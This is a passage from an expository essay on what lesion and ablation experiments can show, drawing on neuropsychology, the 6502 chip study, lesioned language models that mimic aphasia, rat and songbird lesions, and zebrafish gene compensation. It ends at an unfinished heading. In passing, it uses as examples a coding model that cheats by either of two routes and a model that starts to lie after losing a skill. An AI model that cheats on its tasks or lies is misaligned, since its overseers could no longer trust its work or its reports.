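John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988, and again in 2003, that a double dissociation does not generally justify concluding that there are separate modules. Ruling out a single process does not show how many processes there are, or that any of them serves only one task. Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 that researchers using the method assume the modules they are supposed to find. Patients usually have several problems, so researchers look for "pure" cases in which only one module has failed, but they need a theory of the modules to recognize such a case. Each new theory then leads to a search for purer cases and to more modules. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) describe the same difficulty in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*. Because an injury rarely abolishes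 one ability and leaves all others untouched, believers in modules can dismiss a case as impure when skeptics would count it as evidence against modules.

Davies replies that careful neuropsychologists such as Coltheart and Shallice inferred separate modules because modules explained the patients' losses better than the available alternatives did, which is how scientists normally argue from evidence to theory. The objections refute the claim that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules, which these neuropsychologists did not make. Plaut's network is another possible explanation, and researchers have to compare it with the others on all the evidence. Shallice also had a modest standard for separate systems, requiring only that one can work without the other, though perhaps less well.

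The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even Chater, a critic, concludes that one should judge each link between a deficit and a theory on its merits, in the light of other evidence, and Davies says nearly the same. They leave open how strong a given case is. KF's case was strong because a specific theory had ruled it out. A double dissociation between two tasks that no theory had linked would have taught psychologists much less. For the same reason, an ablation experiment on a language model is more informative if the researchers first name a rival explanation that the result could contradict.

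### Removing parts of a processor and a radio

Nobody knows exactly how a brain works, so it is hard to check how often the method gives wrong answers. In their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided that problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

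Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the games. The chip went on sale in 1975, years before either game existed, and its transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. One game may need a particular step to get started while another does not, so it would be a mistake to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a crossed double dissociation. It correctly shows that the chip has more than one part, but not that either part is specific to one game.

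Richard Gregory, a British psychologist, gave a similar warning in 1961. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the rest of the circuit howl, but that does not mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Likewise, if a model starts to lie after it loses a skill, the skill's function was not necessarily to keep it honest.

Disabling parts one at a time also misses redundancy, as with the coding model that had two ways to cheat. Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, one would have to test every combination of intact and damaged parts, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n parts. They divided each half of the brain into eight regions, giving 256 combinations per half, but had data from only 148 stroke patients. They therefore trained a statistical model to predict the missing results and calculated a Shapley value for each region. This measure, from game theory, is the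 average improvement a region brings when regions are added one by one, taken over all possible orders.

In the cheating example, the Shapley value gives each of the two skills half the credit whether the model needs both or can cheat with either one, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

### Artificial aphasia in language models

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful and ungrammatical phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In 2026, several groups damaged language models to see whether the models would fail in similar ways.

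In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts of patients' speech to find the units most involved in imitating each type of aphasia, then damaged those units. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared damage to a model's attention components, which carry information between words, with damage to its feed-forward components, which process each position in the text separately. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) whose removal makes a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, as a patient might. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026)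 added noise to a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 88 stroke patients.

| Study | Models | Damage | Steps of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OLMo, and OLMoE, which uses only a few of its feed-forward blocks for each word | Zeros or random weights in selected feed-forward units | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of units |
| Roll and colleagues | Five models with about 1 billion weights each | Zeros in one of seven weight matrices in a layer | 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the matrix |
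| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Eleven models from four families | Zeros in place of the output of selected attention heads | As many heads as it took to reach the target |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6, with 13 billion weights | Random noise in the weights of one layer | 10% to 100% of units, at ten noise levels |

A crossed double dissociation in a language model would need two lesions and two tasks, with each damaged copy scoring higher than the other on one of the tasks. The tasks should be scored on a measure that general damage should lower, such as the share of correct answers. None of these four experiments shows that pattern, although two come close.

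Wang and colleagues used a text version of a clinical test on which a score below 93.8 out of 100 indicates aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so they barely passed. Scores fell as the damage increased, and they fell further than they did after random damage to the same number of units. The random damage is a good sham control, and the comparison shows that the choice of units mattered. But the score is a weighted total of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so two models with opposite losses could get the same total. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke units lowered the total faster than damage to the Broca units, while in OLMo the two had similar effects at the highest dose. A difference in the total could just mean that one lesion was more severe.

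Roll and colleagues used another language model to score 112,426 outputs for individual symptoms. Damage to attention components caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of answers, close to the 59.4% for feed-forward components, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sound-like form of words. This resembles a crossed pattern, but the differences are small. For example, unclear meaning was about 2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than the average across all lesions.

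Symptoms can also disappear as damage gets worse. A model that produces only punctuation, as some of these did, can no longer choose the wrong word. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the heaviest noise produced mostly missing answers and invented words, rather than errors such as "dog" for "cat". The proof requires scores that change in only one direction as damage increases. Symptoms can increase and then disappear, so mild and severe lesions to the same resource could produce opposite symptoms. Roll and colleagues found that their contrast remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, which makes a difference in severity a less likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they could not match the lesions' effects perfectly.

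They also found that damaged models mostly do not fail like people with aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the patients' and controls' speech samples, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the outputs and 45.2% of the speech samples. In a smaller set that clinicians had scored, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward components reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. A researcher who had damaged only one layer might have concluded that neither component mattered.

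The search for attention heads found a lesion that produced the intended kind of speech in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. But the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The lesions also damaged language on new prompts, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had selected each lesion for its effect on a single answer. Much as with Juola and Plunkett's bell curve, anyone who tries enough lesions will find some that produce the desired errors.

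*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* comes closest to a crossed result in its experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. For each type of aphasia, the researchers computed a vector by subtracting the model's average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average activations on patients' transcripts. On new prompts, experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like when the researchers used the Broca vector, compared with 13 of 77 Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like when they used the Wernicke vector. Unlike the lesions' effects, this crossed pattern carries over to new prompts.

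However, steering adds something to an intact model, and the experts were labeling a style of speech. Each expert gave an answer only one label, so more Broca labels meant fewer answers could be labeled Wernicke. Differences in severity alone could produce the same numbers if mild disruption makes a model fluent but incoherent and stronger disruption breaks up its sentences. The two vectors were also very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 would mean the same direction.

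The researchers also attempted a rescue, which means reversing an intervention to see whether the original behavior returns. When they removed the relevant aphasia direction from the damaged model's activations, the aphasia-like speech stopped in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of those 53 the model produced garbled text instead of normal speech. Removing a random direction instead, as a sham control, stopped the aphasia-like speech in 50 or 51 cases. Without this control, the rescue would have looked like strong evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

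Yang and colleagues instead began with a part they knew was missing from their model. LLaVA works with written word fragments and has no stage for assembling speech sounds, so they predicted that it would not share patients' sound-based errors. They tested whether the pictures that caused a given type of error in patients also caused it in the damaged model. This held for six of eight error types, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The exceptions were similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to the target, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) also reports that similar-sounding words were much rarer in a damaged model than in the patients who made such errors most.

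The prediction could have failed, so this is a better test than a search for resemblances. It is still closer to a single dissociation, because there was no second model that could assemble sounds but lacked competition between meanings. Errors that patients make rarely or inconsistently would also give low correlations, regardless of what the model lacks. The human data may also build the separation into the result. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that a language model's errors of meaning and errors of sound were matched to different areas of the human brain, but the tool that matched them had learned from patients in whom the two kinds of error were already separate.

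## Temporary and permanent lesions in rats and songbirds

The patients in the previous section had permanent injuries, and psychologists tested them after their brains had had time to adjust. In animals, neuroscientists can also switch off part of the brain for minutes or hours. This can also mislead researchers about what the part does, even though it leaves the brain little time to compensate. In 2015, Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard University found that rats and songbirds performed a learned skill badly when the researchers briefly silenced a brain area, but kept the skill or soon regained it when the researchers destroyed the same area.

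### A skill that survives the loss of motor cortex

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to earn a drink. Over months of training, each rat developed its own elaborate sequence of movements that produced this timing, and repeated it precisely. The researchers then destroyed the rats' motor cortex, which most neuroscientists thought was involved in both learning and performing such skills. On the first day of training after the surgery, each rat made the same movements as before. But rats that lost their motor cortex before any training could not learn such a sequence.

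Someone who tested only the trained rats might have concluded that motor cortex had nothing to do with the skill. Kawai's group thinks that motor cortex "tutors" deeper parts of the brain during learning, and that those parts can then perform the skill alone. Similarly, a capability might help a language model acquire a habit during training but play no part in the habit afterwards, in which case removing the capability from the trained model would not reveal its earlier role.

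*The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production* (Kawai, 2014) had already found some of the limits of this result. Rats that had learned to make precise movements with a joystick got worse after losing their motor cortex. Rats that knew the lever task before the lesion could still learn to adjust their timing, so they had not lost all ability to learn.

### Silencing the same area for a short time

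In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. They treated only the side opposite the rat's preferred paw, waited an hour and a half, and tested the rat for ten minutes, which was too short for it to learn to compensate. A trial counted as a success if the interval was within 20% of the target, or between 560 and 840 milliseconds for most of the rats. The rats succeeded far less often than usual and their paw movements became irregular, while injections of salt solution made no measurable difference. Two rats also received larger doses, after which they made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

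The lesions in Kawai's experiment destroyed more than 23 cubic millimeters of tissue, and Otchy's group estimated that the drug reached a much smaller volume. Silencing a smaller volume therefore did more harm than destroying a larger one. In one rat that underwent both procedures, the weakest concentration of muscimol disrupted its presses, but it performed normally when the researchers next tested it, ten days after they destroyed its motor cortex.

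In five other rats, the group used light to activate neurons in motor cortex instead of silencing them. This also disrupted the skill, even when the light lasted only 50 milliseconds. The same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat, so it probably didn't disrupt the skill just by jerking the paw. Since adding activity and removing it both disrupted the skill, the problem may be the sudden change in the signals that motor cortex sends elsewhere.

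### Songs that fall apart and return

The group studied zebra finches to find out what happens elsewhere, because neuroscientists know the circuit for their song much better. An adult male repeats a short courtship song it learned when young. Researchers believe an area called HVC generates the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

When Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into Nif on both sides of the brain, all five birds sang something like the babbling of young finches. Adults without HVC sing in much the same way. As a sham control, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change. This made it unlikely that the drug had leaked into HVC.

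In five other birds, they destroyed Nif completely on both sides. These birds did not sing until two days after surgery, and by then the length and noisiness of their syllables did not differ measurably from before. But their song was still slower than normal a week after surgery, so recovery was complete only on some measures.

To observe the first hours after a lesion, the researchers also placed electrodes in HVC and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were awake. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds. These four started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly distorted. HVC's background activity dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 63% of the lost activity returned in that time and about 95% within ten hours. The songs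 were back to their old form by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

Across all eleven birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its earlier pattern, with a correlation of −0.91. This supports the conclusion that the loss of input from Nif, not the electric current itself, disrupted HVC.

### Loss of function at a distance

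HVC later produced the song without Nif, so it did not need information from Nif for this. But it depended on Nif for excitation, and many of its neurons could no longer fire properly when that excitation suddenly stopped.

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the term "diaschisis" for a loss of function at a distance from an injury. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, he discussed the idea in 1897, first used the term in 1902, and thought that function could return passively as the effect wore off. The effect can begin at once. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when researchers silenced motor cortex in monkeys, neurons in a connected area changed their activity in both hemispheres as soon as the monkeys' grasping began to worsen.

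Otchy's group simulated how HVC might recover, using a model of 1,200 neurons in a chain of 80 groups. Each group excited the next, and every neuron also received input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons no longer reached the voltage at which they fire, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out partway. The researchers then let the neurons adjust. After each simulated song, a neuron that had not fired lowered its firing threshold by a millionth of a volt, and one that had fired too much raised it by the same amount. After several thousand songs, activity reached the end of the chain again.

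This rule only returns each neuron to its normal level of activity, a process called homeostasis. It doesn't specify what the song should be, and the song returns because the connections that store it are still there. The model also predicted that songs would be slower and would more often stop early just after the lesion, as happened in real birds. But two other ways of adjusting the neurons worked about as well in the simulation, so the model doesn't show which mechanism the birds use.

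Otchy and colleagues call an area "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behavior needs and the rest of the system lacks. They call it "permissive" if the behavior currently depends on the area's activity but not on any information from it. A permissive area is like the oxygen in the earlier fire example, except that the brain may be able to do without it after a few days. An area can be instructive for one thing and permissive for another. Motor cortex seems to be instructive when a rat learns the lever sequence but permissive when the rat later performs it.

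Ablating part of a language model at run time is more like temporarily inactivating a brain area with an injection than permanently lesioning it. Even a large drop in performance may therefore mean only that the ablated part was permissive, meaning that the rest of the model needed it to perform the task but it did not perform the task itself.

### Recovery or relearning?

Neuroscientists' usual explanation for recovery from brain damage is that the brain relearns the skill, or finds a new way to perform it, using the parts that remain. If that happened here, the destroyed areas may have been instructive after all.

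The speed of recovery is weak evidence of whether an animal relearned a behavior. The finches' songs returned within two days, but relearning can be that fast. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which animals lost the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The animals recovered a whisker-based skill in about two days, but only through experience. Conversely, a slow recovery need not involve the usual learning process. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, researchers silenced the inhibitory neurons in finches' HVC, and the song took several weeks to recover. It recovered without LMAN, an area that finches need for normal changes to their song.

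Recovery is better evidence against relearning when the animal hasn't practiced. Otchy's group therefore chose skills that animals don't practice by accident, unlike walking or seeing. The rats had no practice between the surgery and their first test, and the finches with lesions on both sides did not sing until their songs had recovered. Practice could have contributed to some of the other results. When Otchy and colleagues compared average success rates, they used the lesioned rats' second week of training. The finches with lesions on one side sang while they were recovering, although the timing of their HVC activity improved mainly overnight.

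The rats also recovered their own old movements, whereas a rat that relearned the sequence might well have settled on different ones. Kawai's group had shown that rats without a motor cortex could not learn such a sequence from scratch. These rats could still adjust the timing of a sequence they already knew, so practice might have repaired a small error, but it could hardly have restored the whole skill on the first day.

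Researchers can also remove a second area. If that area took over the function after the first lesion, removing it should bring the deficit back in recovered animals but do little lasting harm to intact ones. If it was already performing the function before the first lesion, removing it should harm both. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions, describes two areas that can do the same job. Animals that permanently lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary trouble with rapid eye movements, but those that lose both have lasting trouble. The earlier table shows the same pattern for a model that can cheat with either of two skills.

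Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two pathways into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Silencing the pathway from motor cortex prevented rats from learning the lever task but did not affect rats that had already learned it. Silencing the pathway from the thalamus, another deep structure, destroyed the learned sequence, and the rats could not relearn it. The thalamic pathway was therefore already necessary in trained rats with an intact motor cortex, rather than taking over only after a lesion.

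### Areas that animals use but can do without

Some temporary deficits reflect what an area contributes. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, mice could not start or complete a learned reach for a food pellet while researchers silenced their cortex. The paper gives two possible reasons why this result differs from Kawai's. The mice had to reach an exact position, whereas the rats mainly had to learn an interval, and the silencing was more sudden than a lesion. Kawai's joystick experiment supports the first reason, because permanent lesions impaired that task too. But it is hard to tell how much of the deficit came from the sudden silencing without testing a permanent lesion in the reaching task.

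An area's role can depend on what else the animal has learned. Mizes (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Rats that had learned a single automatic sequence could still perform it without motor cortex, but rats that also used the same movements flexibly in other sequences could not. The proposed explanation is that deeper circuits can take over a sequence only if each movement reliably predicts the next.

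Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, advise researchers to examine each method's assumptions, especially when a function is spread over a large network, because the results are then hard to interpret. Temporary silencing can exaggerate an area's role, and a permanent lesion can hide it. Using both methods helps, but if a deficit disappears after a lesion, the area may have been permissive, or it may have been instructive until another area took over its role.

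Quintana's group designed a three-stage test to distinguish these possibilities. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a faint pattern, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex. For six days, they silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at seeing faint patterns on those trials. For the next six days, they silenced it throughout each session. On the first of these days, the mice performed about as well as they had without silencing. They then went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned.

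Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and fall back on another route only when the visual cortex is unavailable for long enough. Brief silencing still affected performance in the third stage, which should not have happened if the mice had permanently switched to another route. It also should not have happened if the visual cortex had been merely permissive, because the areas that depend on its excitation should have adjusted by then. Those areas might have readjusted between sessions, when the visual cortex was active again, but then the mice should have done badly at the start of each session in the second stage, and they did not.

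This contradicts a rule of thumb reported in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, that recovery from a permanent lesion is a hallmark of a permissive area. The argument has one gap, because continuous light reduced the activity of the visual cortex by only 76% in test recordings, and the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. But seven other mice recovered much of their ability after losing the area completely, so the mice more likely used another route. The recovery of those seven was incomplete, but they had also lost many neurons in the connected part of the thalamus, which could explain the remaining deficit.

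| Area and task | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion | Best-supported role in the trained animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, rats' timed lever presses | Severe deficit | Skill intact at the first test | Permissive |
| Nif, finches' song | Song like babbling | Syllables normal after two days, tempo slower | Permissive |
| Visual cortex, mice detecting faint patterns | Severe deficit, but recovery if silencing continues | Deficit, then partial recovery within about a week | Instructive, with a substitute |
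| Whisker cortex, whisker-based task | Deficit | Recovery in about two days, with experience | Unresolved |
| Auditory cortex, mice telling tones apart | Deficit that persists during hours of silencing | Recovery within hours | Unresolved |

Quintana and colleagues cite earlier work in which mice recovered within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but not when researchers silenced it for the same length of time. This is a problem for anyone who uses prolonged silencing as a reversible substitute for a lesion. Destroying tissue may trigger compensation that silencing does not, and geneticists have found a similar difference between deleting a gene and suppressing it.

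## Gene knockouts that show no effect

Geneticists learn what a gene does by disabling it and looking for changes in the animal. Cells copy a gene's DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), then use the mRNA as instructions for building a protein. A knockout changes the DNA, so the animal lacks a working copy of the gene for its whole life and can pass the change on to its offspring. A knockdown temporarily reduces the gene's mRNA or protein without changing the DNA.

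In zebrafish, researchers usually knock a gene down by injecting the newly fertilized egg with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that sticks to the gene's mRNA and keeps the cell from using it. In flies and mammals they often use RNA interference, in which a small piece of RNA makes cells destroy the matching mRNA.

In zebrafish, knocking out a gene often does less harm than knocking it down, even though a knockout removes more of the gene's product. *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (Kok, Shin and colleagues, 2015) describes mutations in more than 20 genes, and only a few of these mutations disturbed the embryo's development. For ten of the genes, other researchers had already published knockdown effects that the mutants did not show. When Kok and colleagues compared published knockdown effects with a larger collection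 of mutants, about 80% of the effects were missing from the mutants.

They suggested that researchers define a gene's function by its mutants, and rely on a morpholino only if it reproduces the mutant's defects. That is a good rule if most knockdown effects are side effects of the morpholino, but a bad one if the mutants have compensated for the lost gene, because they can then look normal even though the gene matters in ordinary fish.

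### Knocking down a gene that is already gone

Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They studied egfl7, a gene for a protein in the material around the cells of blood vessels. Knocking it down with a morpholino causes severe defects in the vessels. They also made a mutant by deleting four letters of the gene's DNA. Cells read mRNA three letters at a time, so losing four changes how everything after the deletion is read, and here it also created an early stop signal. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had bleeding in the brain, but their vessels otherwise looked normal, and mutants grew into fertile adults. The morpholino removed only about 80% of the protein, so a partial loss did far more damage than one that was probably complete.

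The group then injected the morpholino into mutants. Mutants have no working Egfl7 protein to lose, so any harm the morpholino does to them must come from something else. The parents each carried one normal and one mutated copy of the gene, so about a quarter of their offspring should have two normal copies, half one of each, and a quarter two mutated copies. After the injections, the researchers picked out embryos with defects and checked which copies they had.

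| Copies of egfl7 | Share of all offspring | Among 32 embryos with defects, 1 ng | Among 42 embryos with defects, 0.5 ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal | 25% | 17 | 21 |
| One normal, one mutated | 50% | 12 | 20 |
| Two mutated | 25% | 3 | 1 |

If the morpholino caused defects only because it was toxic, embryos with two mutated copies of the gene should have developed them as often as embryos with two normal copies. Based on the counts, embryos with two normal copies were instead about six times as likely to develop defects at the higher dose and about 21 times as likely at the lower dose, although the estimate for the lower dose depends on a single mutant. A different kind of knockdown, which interferes with copying the gene into mRNA, also caused vessel defects.

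To find out what was protecting the mutants, the researchers measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only Emilin3a, which shares a section with Egfl7, differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. mRNA levels for three emilin genes were also higher in mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. When the researchers injected normal embryos with the morpholino and emilin mRNA together, fewer developed circulation defects. The extra emilins therefore probably explain at least part of the mutants' good health.

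This is genetic compensation, in which other genes' RNA or protein levels change to make up for the loss of a gene. Other groups have since obtained the same result with the same test. For example, *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (Sztal, McKaige and colleagues, 2018) reports that zebrafish with a mutation in a muscle gene had only mild defects, did not react to the matching morpholino, and made more of a closely related protein.

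The test would mislead if extra emilins protect blood vessels against many kinds of damage, including a morpholino's side effects. Mutants would then resist the morpholino even if it were toxic. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that avoids this problem by altering only the site where the morpholino binds, in a part of the gene that does not code for protein. The gene should still work, so the fish has nothing to compensate for, but the morpholino can no longer block it. Any defects the morpholino still causes are side effects.

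### How faulty mRNA raises the activity of related genes

Cells sometimes compensate for a knockout because they react to the missing protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes mice that lack the gene Rpl22 but make more of a similar protein, because the Rpl22 protein normally limits production of the similar one. If the missing protein also triggered compensation for egfl7, a knockdown should have the same effect as a knockout, since both deplete the protein. But knocking down egfl7 did not raise the emilins.

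El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, gave four kinds of zebrafish mutant normal mRNA for the gene they lacked. The related genes stayed just as active, so the missing protein was not what had activated them. The group's explanation, called transcriptional adaptation, starts with the mRNA:

1. The mutation puts a stop signal too early in the gene's mRNA.
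2. Cells detect the misplaced signal and break the mRNA down, as they do with most mRNA of this kind.
3. Proteins involved in the breakdown enter the nucleus, where fragments of the mRNA may guide them to genes with a similar sequence.
4. There they recruit other proteins that change how the DNA is packaged, so that cells copy these genes more often.
5. If one of these genes makes a protein that can do the missing protein's job, the animal may look normal.

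The evidence for the second step is strong. Disabling a gene that cells need for this kind of breakdown stopped the mutants from compensating. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that decays quickly made related genes more active, but the same RNA had no such effect if it carried a sequence that protects it from decay. In mouse cells with a mutated gene, at least half of the genes with a similar sequence became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others.

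The group also deleted whole genes, or the stretch of DNA where copying starts, so that cells made little or no mRNA from them. Fish with the whole egfl7 gene deleted had obvious vessel defects, and the activity of their emilin genes rose less than in the earlier mutants. Two permanent knockouts of the same gene had therefore given opposite results. A researcher who had only the mutant with four missing letters could easily have concluded that egfl7 plays no role in blood vessels.

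A second group reached a similar explanation by studying a liver gene, capn3a. Zebrafish had small livers when the gene was knocked down but normal ones when it was mutated, according to ZJU Newsroom's *Hope for treating genetic disorders via genetic compensation response* (2019). In *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) also traced the compensation to mRNA with an early stop signal, and to a group of proteins that alter DNA packaging. The two groups disagree about the trigger. In Ma's model the faulty mRNA works together with these proteins, whereas in El-Brolosy's it must first decay.

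mRNA decay alone does not seem to be enough. RNA interference also destroys mRNA, but it usually does not change the activity of related genes. In *Real-time imaging of transcriptional feedback in nonsense-mediated mRNA decay*, researchers built an mRNA that cuts itself in two, and the fragments did not make cells copy the gene more. However, the artificial cut may not have imitated natural decay well enough.

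More recent work helps explain the third step. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026), researchers switched off genes across the genome to find which ones cells need to compensate. Without the RNA-binding protein ILF3, cells no longer raised the activity of the backup gene. Artificially bringing ILF3 to a gene's RNA raised that gene's activity. The researchers also found short RNA fragments that activate related genes when added to cells. According to the Whitehead Institute, changing the matching sequence weakened the response. This supports the idea that fragments of the decaying mRNA determine which genes respond.

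### Partial compensation

Genes respond because of sequence similarity, so they may not be able to do the missing gene's job. Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, compared three deletions in clh-1, a worm gene for a channel that lets chloride through cell membranes. Normal worms had about 250 offspring.

| Deletion | Early stop signal? | Related genes | Body | Average offspring | Response to a touch on the nose |
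|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ok658 | Yes | One doubles in activity | Normal | 205 | Impaired |
| qa901 | Yes | Two fall by half or more | Wider and shorter | 261 | Impaired |
| qa900 | No | No change | Widest and shortest | 106 | Impaired |

A study of the first mutant alone would have missed the gene's effect on body shape. All three mutants had an impaired response to touch, so nothing made up for that loss. The deletions remove different parts of the gene, which could explain some of the differences. But knocking down clh-1 in normal worms also changed their shape and reduced their offspring, without affecting the related genes. This would be expected if some of the mutants had compensated.

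Compensation can also depend on the type of cell and its age. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports compensation among a family of genes in human cells that were just starting to become neurons, but not in more mature ones or in the brains of adult zebrafish. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element* notes that the compensatory response makes some mutants' defects worse. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* reports no sign of compensation in wild yeast, even though the yeast broke down faulty mRNA.

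Some mutants compensate in another way. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) edited a gene that causes nerve disease in people when it is faulty. Fish that grew from the edited eggs had misshapen nerve fibers, but descendants that inherited a mutation in the gene did not, and they also resisted a morpholino against it. Their faulty mRNA was about as abundant as normal mRNA, so mRNA decay probably did not trigger the compensation. Most of the edited fish died before adulthood, and Buglo's group could not rule out that the survivors had helpful variants of other genes and passed them on. In that case, the researchers would have bred a line of fish that could tolerate the loss, without any individual fish adapting to it.

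### When the knockdown is to blame

Although some mutants compensate for a lost gene, some knockdown effects that are missing in mutants may not have been real. The egfl7 morpholino switched on p53, a gene that responds to cell damage, at 2 or 4 nanograms but not at 1. A high dose of a morpholino can disturb an embryo even if no gene in the fish matches it. In 2014, before Rossi's experiment, the Node's *Out with the old, in with the new* listed several genes whose knockdown had reportedly damaged lymph vessels but whose mutants lacked this damage.

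Rossi's test can also show that a knockdown is at fault. In *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, Scanlan and Robin (2024) studied the fruit fly gene Pinkman (pkm). Flies without the gene developed normally, but strong RNA interference against it killed many before adulthood. The researchers bred flies with both the mutation and the RNA interference. If the mutants had compensated for the loss of pkm, the interference should have done them little harm.

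It harmed the mutants about as much as it harmed flies with a normal gene. The odds of surviving to adulthood were 1.02 times those of normal-gene flies in one mutant line and 1.67 times in the other. The uncertainty ranges, 0.54 to 1.91 and 0.94 to 3.0, both include 1, meaning no difference. Scanlan and Robin conclude that the deaths were side effects. That is the best reading, but the upper part of the second line's range also allows for a real effect of losing pkm.

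The result applies to only one of Scanlan and Robin's three RNA interference constructs. At full strength, the other two left some adult flies stuck in their food. Disabling pkm in the body tissues of flies that had not inherited the mutation had the same effect. Two such different methods would not normally share a side effect, so getting stuck might be a real effect of losing pkm that flies with the inherited mutation compensate for. However, interference against a different gene also left flies stuck, and Scanlan and Robin did not repeat the test with these two constructs.

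There is a third possible reason why a mutant looks normal, which is that its damaged gene still partly works.

| Why the mutant looks normal although the knockdown does harm | Expected effect of the knockdown on the mutant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mutant has compensated | Little or none | egfl7 |
| The knockdown has side effects | About the same harm as in normal animals | pkm |
| The mutated gene still partly works | Some harm, because the knockdown removes what is left | None among these cases |

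A knockdown that harms mutants could therefore mean either side effects or an incomplete knockout. The pkm mutations removed a section that the protein needs to work, so an incomplete knockout is unlikely there. Nobody has run the test on all the genes behind the 80% figure, so it is unclear how many of those missing effects were side effects and how many were real.

### Rescue

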